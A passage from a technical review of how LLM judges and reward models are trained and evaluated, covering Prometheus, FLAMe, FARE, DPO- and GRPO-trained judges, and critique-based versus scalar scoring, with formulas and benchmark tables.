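Human annotators preferred Auto-J's critiques of single responses to GPT-4's in 46.1% of cases and GPT-4's in 36.2%, with the rest tied. An example from the paper shows why these preferences should be interpreted with caution. A user asks how to grill salmon, and the response recommends medium-high heat and 5 to 7 minutes on the first side, "until the skin is crispy and the fish flakes easily with a fork". Auto-J's critique faults the response for omitting cooking times, even though it quotes them, and for not explaining how to tell when the fish is cooked. It gives the response a 5 out of 10. These errors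 probably come from the prompt used to generate the training data, which told GPT-4 to write only about shortcomings. A judge trained on such critiques learns to find faults in every response, even when there are none.

Auto-J did much better at ranking models than at grading individual responses. When the researchers averaged its ratings for each of 53 open models on AlpacaEval, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. (Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the gaps.) For individual responses in another test, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings was only 0.55. Averaging over hundreds of answers hides a lot of the error in individual ratings, which is fine for a leaderboard but not for a developer who needs the right score for one answer.

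### Prometheus

Unlike Auto-J, Prometheus grades with a rubric that the user supplies. Training it required data with many different rubrics, which nobody had, so Kim and colleagues generated the rubrics with GPT-4 and called the resulting dataset the Feedback Collection.

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to invent a new one, then to paraphrase it. Ten rounds produced 1,000 rubrics.
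3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to which it would apply, along with a reference answer that deserved a 5. This made 20,000 instructions.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score, and a critique of each. This made 100,000 responses, with exactly 20,000 at each score.

In the last step the prompt named the score, so the label existed before the response did.

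Generating responses for training makes it easier to balance the scores, which are often lopsided in ordinary grading data. A judge trained on unbalanced scores can do well by guessing the common ones. When the same researchers used 67,500 existing responses from FLASK, so many had the top score that balancing the data left only 30,000. The generation prompt also fixed the number of sentences, so that good and bad responses were about equally long and the judge couldn't use length as a clue.

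Neither a person nor a model graded the finished responses, so a response intended to score 2 kept that label even if it deserved a 4. When GPT-4 later graded responses generated this way, its scores often differed from the intended ones, though some of the difference came from GPT-4's inconsistent grading. The procedure may also explain why the critique of the photosynthesis response praised analogies that weren't there. GPT-4 wrote the response and the critique together, so the critique may describe the intended response rather than the actual one.

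A strong model prompted to write badly also makes different mistakes from a weak model. In the photosynthesis response, for example, the science is correct and the prose is clean. Prometheus was trained on few of the broken sentences and muddled facts that small models produced in 2023.

#### What the training data contributed

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B judge several times, leaving out one part each time. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the intended scores on the team's own test set, using familiar rubrics. It also gives the correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, 80 questions from the Vicuna project.

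| Version | Own test set | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.860 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.837 | 0.355 |
| Without training on critiques | 0.668 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.349 |

The reference answer mattered on both tests. The rubric made a large difference on Vicuna Bench but almost none on Prometheus's own test set, where the judge scored 0.837 without it. Prometheus must have been picking up general signs of quality in GPT-4's deliberately bad responses. Its own test set is therefore a poor measure of whether it follows a rubric, as the project intended it to.

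#### The 0.897 correlation with people

The headline result is a correlation of 0.897 with human graders, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. It rests on 45 responses, each with its own rubric, and nine paid annotators in three groups. With so few items, the difference between Prometheus and GPT-4 means very little. The usual approximation for a correlation r from n items is

95% interval ≈ tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

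For r = 0.897 and n = 45, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, which includes GPT-4's correlation. The lead over GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The 45 items also seem to have been unusually favourable. If two judges both correlate strongly with the same human scores, they can't be far apart from each other. With correlations of 0.897 and 0.882, the correlation between Prometheus and GPT-4 on these items has to be at least

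0.897 × 0.882 − √[(1 − 0.897²)(1 − 0.882²)] ≈ 0.58

assuming that both were compared with the same human scores. On the full Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK sets, it was only about 0.47. GPT-4's correlation with itself on a second run was between 0.84 and 0.95, so its own inconsistency doesn't explain the gap.

One known difference is that the researchers left maths and coding out of the human study. Another example in the paper suggests how much that may have helped Prometheus. A user asked for a C++ program that counts a particular word in a file. The program overwrote the word it should have looked for, so it counted every word. GPT-4 found the mistake and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus called it correct and gave it a 5.

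The annotators also compared critiques, and they preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too harsh. But a specific critique can still be wrong. In one case, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right, which means he is facing south. The response being graded gives east. GPT-4's critique gives the right direction, but the annotators rejected it as too abstract. Prometheus's critique is more detailed but gives the wrong direction, west.

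### What the four data sets have in common

OpenAI's models wrote the reasoning in all four data sets, so all four judges could have learned to prefer their teacher's style, as Liu and colleagues' GPT-4-taught judge did. This bias should be weakest in Auto-J when it compares pairs of responses, because people could reject the verdicts used to train it on that task. Prometheus is most at risk, since GPT-4 also wrote its instructions, responses and reference answers.

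The bad responses in the data also tend to be bad in obvious ways. Small models in 2023 often stopped halfway or missed the point, and GPT-4's intentionally bad responses seem to have been recognisable too. A judge can get most of these cases right by rewarding fluent, complete text, but it would then fail when the more polished response is the wrong one.

Huang and colleagues checked this with LLMBar, a test set that includes four groups of such pairs. PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these groups, where guessing would give 50%, so they preferred the polished wrong answers more often than not. GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Most of the four judges were 7B models, so size explains part of the gap to GPT-4, but a weak judge with no bias would still score about 50%.

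All four teams tested their judges mainly on data that resembled the training data. PandaLM's test used responses from the same five models as its training data, JudgeLM's drew on the same pool of questions, Auto-J's came from mostly the same preference data sets, and Prometheus's was generated with the same GPT-4 procedure. A second judge that Kim and colleagues trained, on FLASK data with only 12 rubrics, illustrates how much this matters. It beat Prometheus on the FLASK test, 0.517 to 0.467, but lost on Vicuna Bench, 0.307 to 0.466.

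Huang and colleagues also asked whether these tests require a large language model. They trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that assigns labels instead of writing text, on each judge's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM-7B, and on PandaLM's test it beat PandaLM by 72.3% to 69.0%. It also came close to Prometheus, with a correlation of 0.835 against 0.864. It fell far behind only on Auto-J's test, at 31.7% against 53.6%, perhaps because a few thousand examples were too few for a model that started with less knowledge. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one particular task.

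A classifier of this kind should have trouble when the task changes. PandaLM and JudgeLM were trained only on pairs of responses, Prometheus only on single responses with a rubric and a reference, and none of the four on long conversations. Their accuracy dropped when Huang and colleagues gave them each other's formats, and Prometheus 2 later added pairwise training. The judges had also become worse at following instructions about their output. When the researchers asked PandaLM and JudgeLM to explain before giving a verdict, both models still gave the verdict first.

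## How have training methods changed since 2024?

Developers trained the first judges to imitate an OpenAI model, usually in one grading format. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes two later steps. Developers first added preference optimisation, which also shows the judge examples of bad grading. They then turned to reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and earns a reward if its verdict is right. Over the same period, the largest data sets grew to millions of examples, and many judges learned to grade in several formats.

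### Merging a pointwise and a pairwise judge

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues paired the responses in the original judge's training data. Each instruction has five responses, which make ten pairs, for 200,000 pairs in all. The response with the higher intended score is labeled the better one, and GPT-4 wrote a comparison for each pair.

The researchers then trained one copy of Mistral-7B on the single responses and another on the pairs, and merged the two. This is possible because both copies have the same structure, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The simplest version is a weighted average:

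θ_merged = α · θ_pointwise + (1 − α) · θ_pairwise

With equal weighting (α = 0.5), a weight of 0.30 in one copy and 0.50 in the other becomes 0.40 in the merged model. Prometheus 2 uses a variant called DARE-Linear, which first discards a random share of the changes that fine-tuning made and scales up the rest. The merged judge handles both formats and takes no more compute to run than either original. A larger version merges copies of Mixtral-8x7B in the same way.

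An alternative is to train one model on both data sets together. The table compares the options by their average correlation with GPT-4 on three pointwise benchmarks and their average agreement with people on three pairwise benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B, pointwise | Mistral-7B, pairwise | Mixtral, pointwise | Mixtral, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
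| Single responses only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on single responses alone, joint training made both models worse at pointwise grading, while merging made them better. (The 0.624 average seems to include a FLASK score that belongs to the larger model. With the FLASK score of 0.617 the paper gives elsewhere, the average is 0.610, which doesn't change the order.) The benefit for pairwise grading is less certain. For Mistral-7B, merging beat joint training by only 0.4 points on average and was more than 5 points worse on one of the three benchmarks.

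Averaging several models often helps by itself, so Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of judges that had learned the same format from different random starting points. This slightly lowered the scores, to 0.517 for pointwise grading and 72.2% for pairwise. The gain therefore seems to come from combining the two formats. Pairwise training also helped pointwise grading more than pointwise training helped pairwise grading. The researchers don't know why merging works, but their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough to be compatible and different enough for each to improve the other.

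The full results cover eight benchmarks. The first four rows are correlations and the last four are accuracies without ties.

| Benchmark | Labels from | Mixtral, prompted | Prometheus 2 7B | Prometheus 2 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench | GPT-4 | 0.566 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.694 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 0.551 | 0.548 | 0.665 | 0.717 |
| FLASK | People | 0.420 | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.573 |
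| Feedback Bench | GPT-4 | 0.673 | 0.882 | 0.898 | 0.788 |
| HHH Alignment | People | 77.4% | 74.7% | 85.5% | 94.6% |
| MT-Bench votes | People | 71.4% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 77.7% |
| Auto-J's test | People | 73.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Preference Bench | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 93.3% | 90.7% | 89.9% |

Prometheus 2 beats Claude 3 Opus only on Feedback Bench and Preference Bench, which its developers built the same way as its training data. The larger Prometheus 2 judge scored 8 points higher than prompted Mixtral on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only half a point higher on the MT-Bench votes.

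### Broader data

Prometheus 2 still learned to grade entirely from GPT-4. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) instead introduced FLAMe, a judge trained on human labels. The researchers gathered 5.3 million judgments in 102 tasks from evaluations that others had published. In some tasks, the judge chooses the better of two chatbot responses. In others, it decides whether an article supports every claim in a summary, or which of two programs has the bug. The researchers left out labels from models such as GPT-4 because the labels might contain errors and because of the providers' terms of use. They spent three to four hours on each data set, writing instructions and converting it to a common format.

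FLAMe is a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM-2-24B. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or about 960,000 examples, less than a fifth of the collection. Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, rose from 62.9% to 86.0%. Scores also improved on nine of the eleven other benchmarks. One stayed the same and one fell by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error because most tests used a sample of 256 examples.

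To find out which data helped, Vu and colleagues took a partly trained FLAMe and briefly trained it on one task at a time. They rated each task's effect on each RewardBench category from −1 (harmful) to +2 (helpful), and gave the helpful tasks more weight in a new mixture. A model trained on this mixture reached 87.0% on RewardBench after 5,000 steps of 8 examples each, or 40,000 examples in total. The choice of data seems to have mattered more than the amount, at least on this benchmark. But the researchers had used RewardBench to choose the mixture, so the 87.0% doesn't fairly measure how the judge would do on new data. They acknowledged this, and also found that RewardBench scores correlated only weakly with scores on their other tests.

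Another FLAMe variant shows how little training it can take to raise a RewardBench score. Training the finished FLAMe for 50 more steps, with 8 examples per step, raised its accuracy from 86.0% to 87.8%. Most of the gain was in the "Chat Hard" category, which rose from 66.2% to 75.7%. The 400 examples came from four data sets that FLAMe had already trained on, so they probably taught it little about grading. They may have shifted it towards the kind of comparison that RewardBench uses.

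FLAMe is built on PaLM 2, whose weights Google never released, so outsiders can't run it, but later open judges borrowed its approach to data. The largest of these efforts is Salesforce's FARE (*Foundational Automatic Evaluators*), for which Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million examples in five formats: comparing two responses, rating a single response, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer against a reference, and checking an answer without one.

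About 1.4 million examples came from existing data sets. These were mostly about chat, so the researchers made the rest. For tool use, they took correct function calls and added errors, such as an extra argument. For questions with known answers, they sampled up to 20 responses from a range of models and sorted them into right and wrong. Both methods produce reliable labels without needing labels from a teacher model.

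The labels came without critiques, so FARE had to learn from its own. The method is called rejection sampling:

1. The judge writes four judgments of each example.
2. The researchers keep one judgment with the correct verdict, chosen at random. If all four are wrong, they drop the example.
3. They fine-tune the judge on what remains, then repeat with new examples.

The smaller judge went through about 50 rounds of this and the larger one about 10. The table compares them with the general models that a user could download instead.

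| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (reasoning) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench | 43.6 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 64.8 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench (misleading style) | 79.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 64.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench (finding wrong steps) | 56.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

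The largest gains are in tool use and in finding wrong steps, which few earlier judges had trained for. On PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, FARE-8B is slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-8B. This comparison understates the benefit of the training method a little, because Xu and colleagues started FARE-8B from a weaker version of Qwen3 that is easier to fine-tune. FARE-8B improved on that version on all six benchmarks.

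In one ablation, each training round began with the examples the judge had judged correctly in all four attempts and ended with those it had got right only once. This order raised the ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0 and barely changed the pairwise average. More training data seems to reduce position bias. Over the course of training, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped rose from 72.6% to 82.3% for the smaller judge and from 77.8% to 82.9% for the larger one.

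FARE also shows that joint training on several formats doesn't have to hurt performance, although it did in the Prometheus 2 experiments. The two projects differ in base model, data and method, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

### Wrong answers made on purpose

FARE's sorting method only works for questions with a known answer. For open-ended requests, a developer without human labels needs another way to know which response is worse. Prometheus used GPT-4 to write deliberately bad responses, but they were often bad in obvious ways. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses a better method, in which a model answers an instruction normally, then writes a similar but different instruction and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer is fluent and well organised but doesn't address the original instruction.

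In the photosynthesis example from the start of this reference, the altered instruction might ask how plants take up water. A good answer to that question would look convincing next to response 2, and a judge would have to check it against the original request to reject it. The early judges failed on pairs of this kind.

Researchers at Meta used 20,582 real user prompts that a model had classified as reasoning tasks. Mixtral-8x22B wrote two answers to each prompt and the first round of judgments. In later rounds, a judge based on Llama-3-70B graded each pair of answers up to 15 times, and the researchers kept one correct judgment, much as FARE's developers later did. After each round, the Meta team retrained the original Llama model on these judgments and used the retrained model to produce the next round. The method needs no human labels, but it does depend partly on another model.

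| | RewardBench | Chat Hard part | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 75.4 | 58.9 | 77.8 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The judge gained 12.9 points on RewardBench but only about one point on MT-Bench, and the MT-Bench gain came entirely in the first round of training. Later rounds mainly improved its score on RewardBench's Chat Hard category. Many pairs in that category come from LLMBar, where the worse response was often also written for a slightly different instruction. The judge may therefore have become very good at detecting one kind of mistake.

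The main ablation supports altering the instructions to produce bad answers. A judge trained this way scored 83.8 on RewardBench after one round, compared with 80.7 when the researchers asked the model directly for a bad answer. They also ran the same procedure with HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled examples. The judge trained on human labels scored higher than the altered-instructions judge after one round (85.6) and slightly lower after the last (87.0). It kept a clear lead on the reasoning part of the benchmark, scoring 85.1 in the last round against 81.0.

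### Learning from bad judgments

Rejection sampling discards incorrect judgments, although they contain useful information. Correct and incorrect judgments of the same pair of responses often share most of their text, such as a summary of each response and remarks on clarity. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) argues that a judge trained only on correct judgments may learn this shared text and miss the part that decides the verdict. Atla, a company that develops judges, reports in *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* that ordinary fine-tuning alone made its model worse than the base model.

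Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both. For an input x with a good judgment y⁺ and a bad one y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the judge in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the judge is held to its starting point. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the good judgment twice as likely as before and the bad one half as likely, the bracket becomes 2 × log 2, or about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63.

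The best-known judge of this kind is SFR-Judge, also from Salesforce. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, had Llama-3.1-70B write 20 judgments for each input and sorted them by whether the verdict matched a known label. They made 680,000 preference pairs of three types:

- **Judgments with critiques (70%).** The good example reaches the right verdict and the bad one doesn't.
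- **Verdicts alone (15%).** In a long critique only a few words determine the verdict, so the training signal for those words is weak. Removing the critique puts all of it on the verdict.
- **Response deduction (15%).** The judge sees a correct judgment and has to reconstruct the response that it describes. The original response is the good example, and a smaller model's attempt is the bad one.

The loss combines DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the good examples. In their ablations, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning alone did worse, that response deduction helped, and that the verdict-only pairs were important even for a judge that writes critiques at inference time.

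The judges come in versions with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The largest scored 92.7 on RewardBench. Its base model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 82.2 with prompting alone in the *Self-Taught Evaluators* tests, so training added roughly 10 points. Averaged over seven pairwise benchmarks, the 70B judge scored 84.3, the 8B judge 80.9 and GPT-4o 76.8. These averages are somewhat inflated because, on every benchmark except RewardBench, the researchers ran each judge with the responses in both orders and reported the better run, which a user can't identify in advance.

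Developers have used DPO for judges in several other ways, which differ mainly in where the preferred and rejected judgments in each training pair come from. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* samples eight judgments per input from the judge itself and pairs the right ones with the wrong ones. *FairJudge* uses a stronger teacher's judgment as the preferred example and one from the current judge or a weaker judge as the rejected example. This can pass on the teacher's biases. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) first uses fine-tuning to teach the judge the format of a step-by-step evaluation, then uses DPO to teach it to find the errors.

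### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

DPO usually trains the judge on good and bad judgments collected before training starts. As the judge improves, it stops making the mistakes in those examples and makes new ones that the examples don't cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the judge write new judgments throughout training. Each example needs only a label with the correct verdict, because a program can check whether the judge's verdict matches it.

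Most of these judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The judge writes several judgments of the same example, and each gets a reward r. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes judgments with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Two other terms limit how much the model can change in one step and how far it can drift from its starting point.

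If six of the eight judgments in a group are right, and a right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgment then gets an advantage A of +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. If only two are right, each of them gets +1.73, so a rare success on a difficult example counts for more than a routine one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the judge learns nothing from the example.

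For scores on a scale, a right-or-wrong reward wastes information, because it treats a near miss like a wild guess. One alternative is to base the reward on the squared error. On a scale from 0 to 9 the largest possible error is 9, so the reward for a score s and a label s* is

r = (81 − (s − s*)²) / 81

If the label is 8, a judge that predicts 6 gets a reward of (81 − 4)/81 = 0.95, and one that predicts 3 gets 0.69. GRPO uses only how each reward compares with the others in its group, so a judgment with a high reward can still have a negative advantage, A. If four judgments predict 8, 8, 7 and 6, their rewards are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.95, and the 6 gets an A of −1.68.

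#### JudgeLRM

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because it tests both on the same base models and data. It uses Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and JudgeLM's 100,000 pairs, with GPT-4's scores as labels. The judge reasons before scoring both responses. Its reward has four parts, shown here for a pair that GPT-4 scored 8 and 5.

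| Judge's scores | Correct format | Right winner | Close to the label | Gap at least as wide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward depends most on whether the judge picks the better response. The last part of the reward is meant to make the judge more decisive, so it gives a slightly higher score for exaggerating the difference between two responses than for understating it.

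| Agreement with the labels | PandaLM's test (people) | JudgeLM's test (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 70.6% | 83.6% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 77.7% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3% | 83.7% |

Reinforcement learning was barely better than fine-tuning on JudgeLM's own test but 5 to 7 points better on the human labels, even though both versions were trained on GPT-4's scores. This fits the idea that fine-tuning teaches a judge to copy its teacher while reinforcement learning teaches something more general. But the gain could also come from reasoning. JudgeLM's data put the scores before the reasons, so the fine-tuned versions probably gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The experiment would then have tested reinforcement learning and reasoning together.

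Removing the rewards for closeness and decisiveness lowered the 7B judge's agreement with people from 78.3% to 75.8%. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning left agreement unchanged but lowered the F1 score, which gives more weight to rare verdicts such as ties, from 75.1 to 71.3.

The paper's main claim is that JudgeLRM-7B outperforms DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. JudgeLRM-7B has the higher F1 score, but DeepSeek-R1 is 0.4 points ahead on plain agreement, at 78.7%. With 999 test pairs, that difference is too small to be meaningful, so the two models are about equal on this test, which is still a good result for a 7B model.

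#### J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM

Several larger judges appeared in the same months of 2025. To reduce position bias, J1 adds a training reward for consistent judgments when the two responses swap places. According to *JudgePanel* (2026), J1's developers have released neither the code nor the trained model. RM-R1 starts from Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. During training, it may write its own reference answer before grading, which helps if the answer is right but can badly mislead the judge if it is wrong.

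DeepSeek-GRM relies more on extra computation when grading. It judges the same responses many times, and a second model, MetaRM, picks out the more reliable judgments. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, using 32 judgments and MetaRM raised the 27B version's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 59.8% to 63.2%. A majority vote over 32 judgments raised J1-70B's accuracy less, from 72.8% to 73.6%.

Xu and colleagues present FARE as evidence that more data and simple rejection sampling can beat reinforcement learning. Their JudgeBench results, which count a verdict only if it is right in both orders, so that guessing would score 25%, look like this:

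| Judge | Method | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| J1-8B | GRPO | 42.0 |
| RM-R1-14B | GRPO | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompting only | 52.3 |
| RM-R1-32B | GRPO | 54.3 |
| FARE-8B | Rejection sampling | 55.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Prompting only | 59.4 |
| J1-70B | GRPO | 60.0 |
| FARE-20B | Rejection sampling | 64.3 |

FARE-8B beats J1-8B by 13.7 points, but Qwen3-8B beats J1-8B by 10.3 points with no judge training. gpt-oss-20B, also without judge training, nearly matches J1-70B. Most of FARE's lead could therefore come from newer base models. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model and the same data. Until someone does that at scale, the practical case for rejection sampling is that it takes less compute and is more stable, while reinforcement learning has the advantage of also learning from wrong judgments.

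Developers can train small judges with either DPO or online reinforcement learning. *Think-J* (2025) first taught a judge to reason using a small starting dataset, then improved it with one of these two methods. *JURIST* (2026) trained small judges of computer code with GRPO, DPO and two related methods.

### Beyond right and wrong

Work from the second half of 2026 mostly aims to extract more information from each label. A right-or-wrong reward gives the same credit to every word of a judgment, including reasoning mistakes that didn't change the verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this reward also ignores any written explanation that comes with a label. If a human grader notes that response B won because it followed the word limit, GRPO uses only the "B". The paper's method uses such explanations to train the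 judge at selected points in its judgment, because the usual reward gives no direct guidance on which criteria to choose and how to weigh them.

Developers can also reward several qualities at once, as JudgeLRM does, but adding the rewards together loses information. A judgment with the right format and the wrong verdict can get the same total as one with the wrong format and the right verdict. *JudgePanel*, which trains a compact judge to imitate a discussion among several judges, cites this problem with GRPO. One solution is to compare the rewards for each quality separately across the group before combining them.

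A third problem is that right-or-wrong rewards don't encourage a judge to express uncertainty. A judge that guesses between two options still earns the full reward half the time. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trains a judge whose scores are meant to work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are correct. This is almost the opposite of JudgeLRM's bonus for decisive scores. Calibrated scores would be comparable across questions, unlike those of ordinary reward models.

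*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge without verdict labels. The judge learns to tell reference answers from the policy's answers, while the policy learns to write answers that the judge takes for references. The judge sees only the question and the final answer, never the policy's reasoning. If the judge improves too quickly, it rejects all the policy's answers and the policy has nothing to learn from, so the researchers sometimes pause the judge's training. A second copy of the judge, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's, supplies the rewards. With judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the method matched training with an exact answer checker on integer multiplication. Multiplication is a convenient test because a program can check the results, but each question has only one right answer, whereas a good response to an open-ended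 request may look nothing like the reference.

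## Is a judge that writes a critique better than one that outputs only a score?

Evidence from the first open judges is mixed on whether critiques help. Leaving critiques out of the training data made Prometheus much worse but barely changed Auto-J's accuracy. Critiques also take up most of the computation in a judgment, since the verdict is only a few tokens. Scalar reward models output only a score, and some small ones now do better on judge benchmarks than much larger models that write out their reasons.

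### How a model outputs a score

The last layer of a language model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To build a scalar reward model, developers replace this layer with a reward head, a small layer that outputs a single number. The model reads the instruction and the response, and the head usually computes the score from the internal state at the final token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

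A new head starts with random weights, and developers normally train it together with the rest of the model on preference pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that a grader prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For a pair with winner w and loser l, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives the training loss as

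L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the model gives the kitchen explanation of photosynthesis a 2 and the technical one a 1. With a difference of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a grader prefers the kitchen explanation. The loss is 0.31 if the grader did prefer it and 1.31 if the grader preferred the technical one, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Once the response the grader preferred leads by 4 points, the implied probability is 98%, the loss is 0.02, and the pair has almost no further effect on training.

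Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only their difference. Bradley–Terry scores can therefore rank responses to one instruction, but they can't show whether any of those responses is good enough. A rubric that describes what each score means is meant to do that.

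### Why the order of critique and verdict matters

A generative judge keeps the original last layer and writes its judgment one token at a time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the standard formula for the probability of an output y for an input x:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The probability of each token depends only on the input and on earlier tokens, so when a judge such as JudgeLM gives its scores first, the reasons it writes afterward can't change them.

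If a judge writes its critique before its verdict, the critique can influence the verdict, and the judge can catch a mistake while writing it. But the model's internal state may already favour one response before it writes anything, and the critique may then only supply arguments for that response.

### A critique followed by a score

A single model can combine both designs. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) kept the word-prediction layer and added a reward head beside it. The model first writes a critique of a single response, and the reward head then outputs a score based on the instruction, the response and the critique.

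Training takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to write critiques like those of a teacher, Llama-3.1-405B.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critique of every response in the training data, and discard the teacher's.
3. Train the reward head on these new critiques with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a weighted next-word loss so that the model doesn't forget how to write critiques.

On RewardBench, the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for an 8B model and 5.84 points for a 70B model, compared with ordinary scalar models built on the same Llama 3 bases. These gains depended on the second step, training the head on the model's own critiques. Training it on the teacher's critiques instead lowered average accuracy by 5.60 points for the 8B model, more than its gain, and by 3.03 points for the 70B model. The head had learned to rely on better critiques than the model could write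 itself.

The gain in accuracy on pairs led to a smaller gain in the quality of the responses that the model selected. With best-of-16 sampling, the win rate on 500 difficult prompts rose by 1.84 points with the 8B model and 0.89 with the 70B model. Llama-3.1-405B judged these wins and was also the teacher that chose the better response in every training pair, so the test partly measures agreement with the teacher. The critique-writing models also trained on the teacher's critiques, which the ordinary models never saw, so some of the gain may come from that extra material rather than from writing a critique before each score.

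Critiques can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on their quality. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) fed critiques from various models to a scalar model based on LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy on reasoning pairs from 54.5% to 75.0%, while those of the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43.1%. Without critiques, the model scored only 20% on chat pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a better model. *MM-RLHF* (2025) later used the critique-then-score design for models that handle images, with targets based on human annotations.

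### The probability of a "Yes"

Zhang and colleagues get a number without adding a reward head. Their judge reads a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that it gives to the token "Yes". Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number is meaningful for a single response. In the full version, the judge first writes a step-by-step check of the solution. Because one check may contain a mistake, the researchers sample K of them, normally 32, and average:

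score = (1/K) · Σ p("Yes" | problem, solution, check_k)

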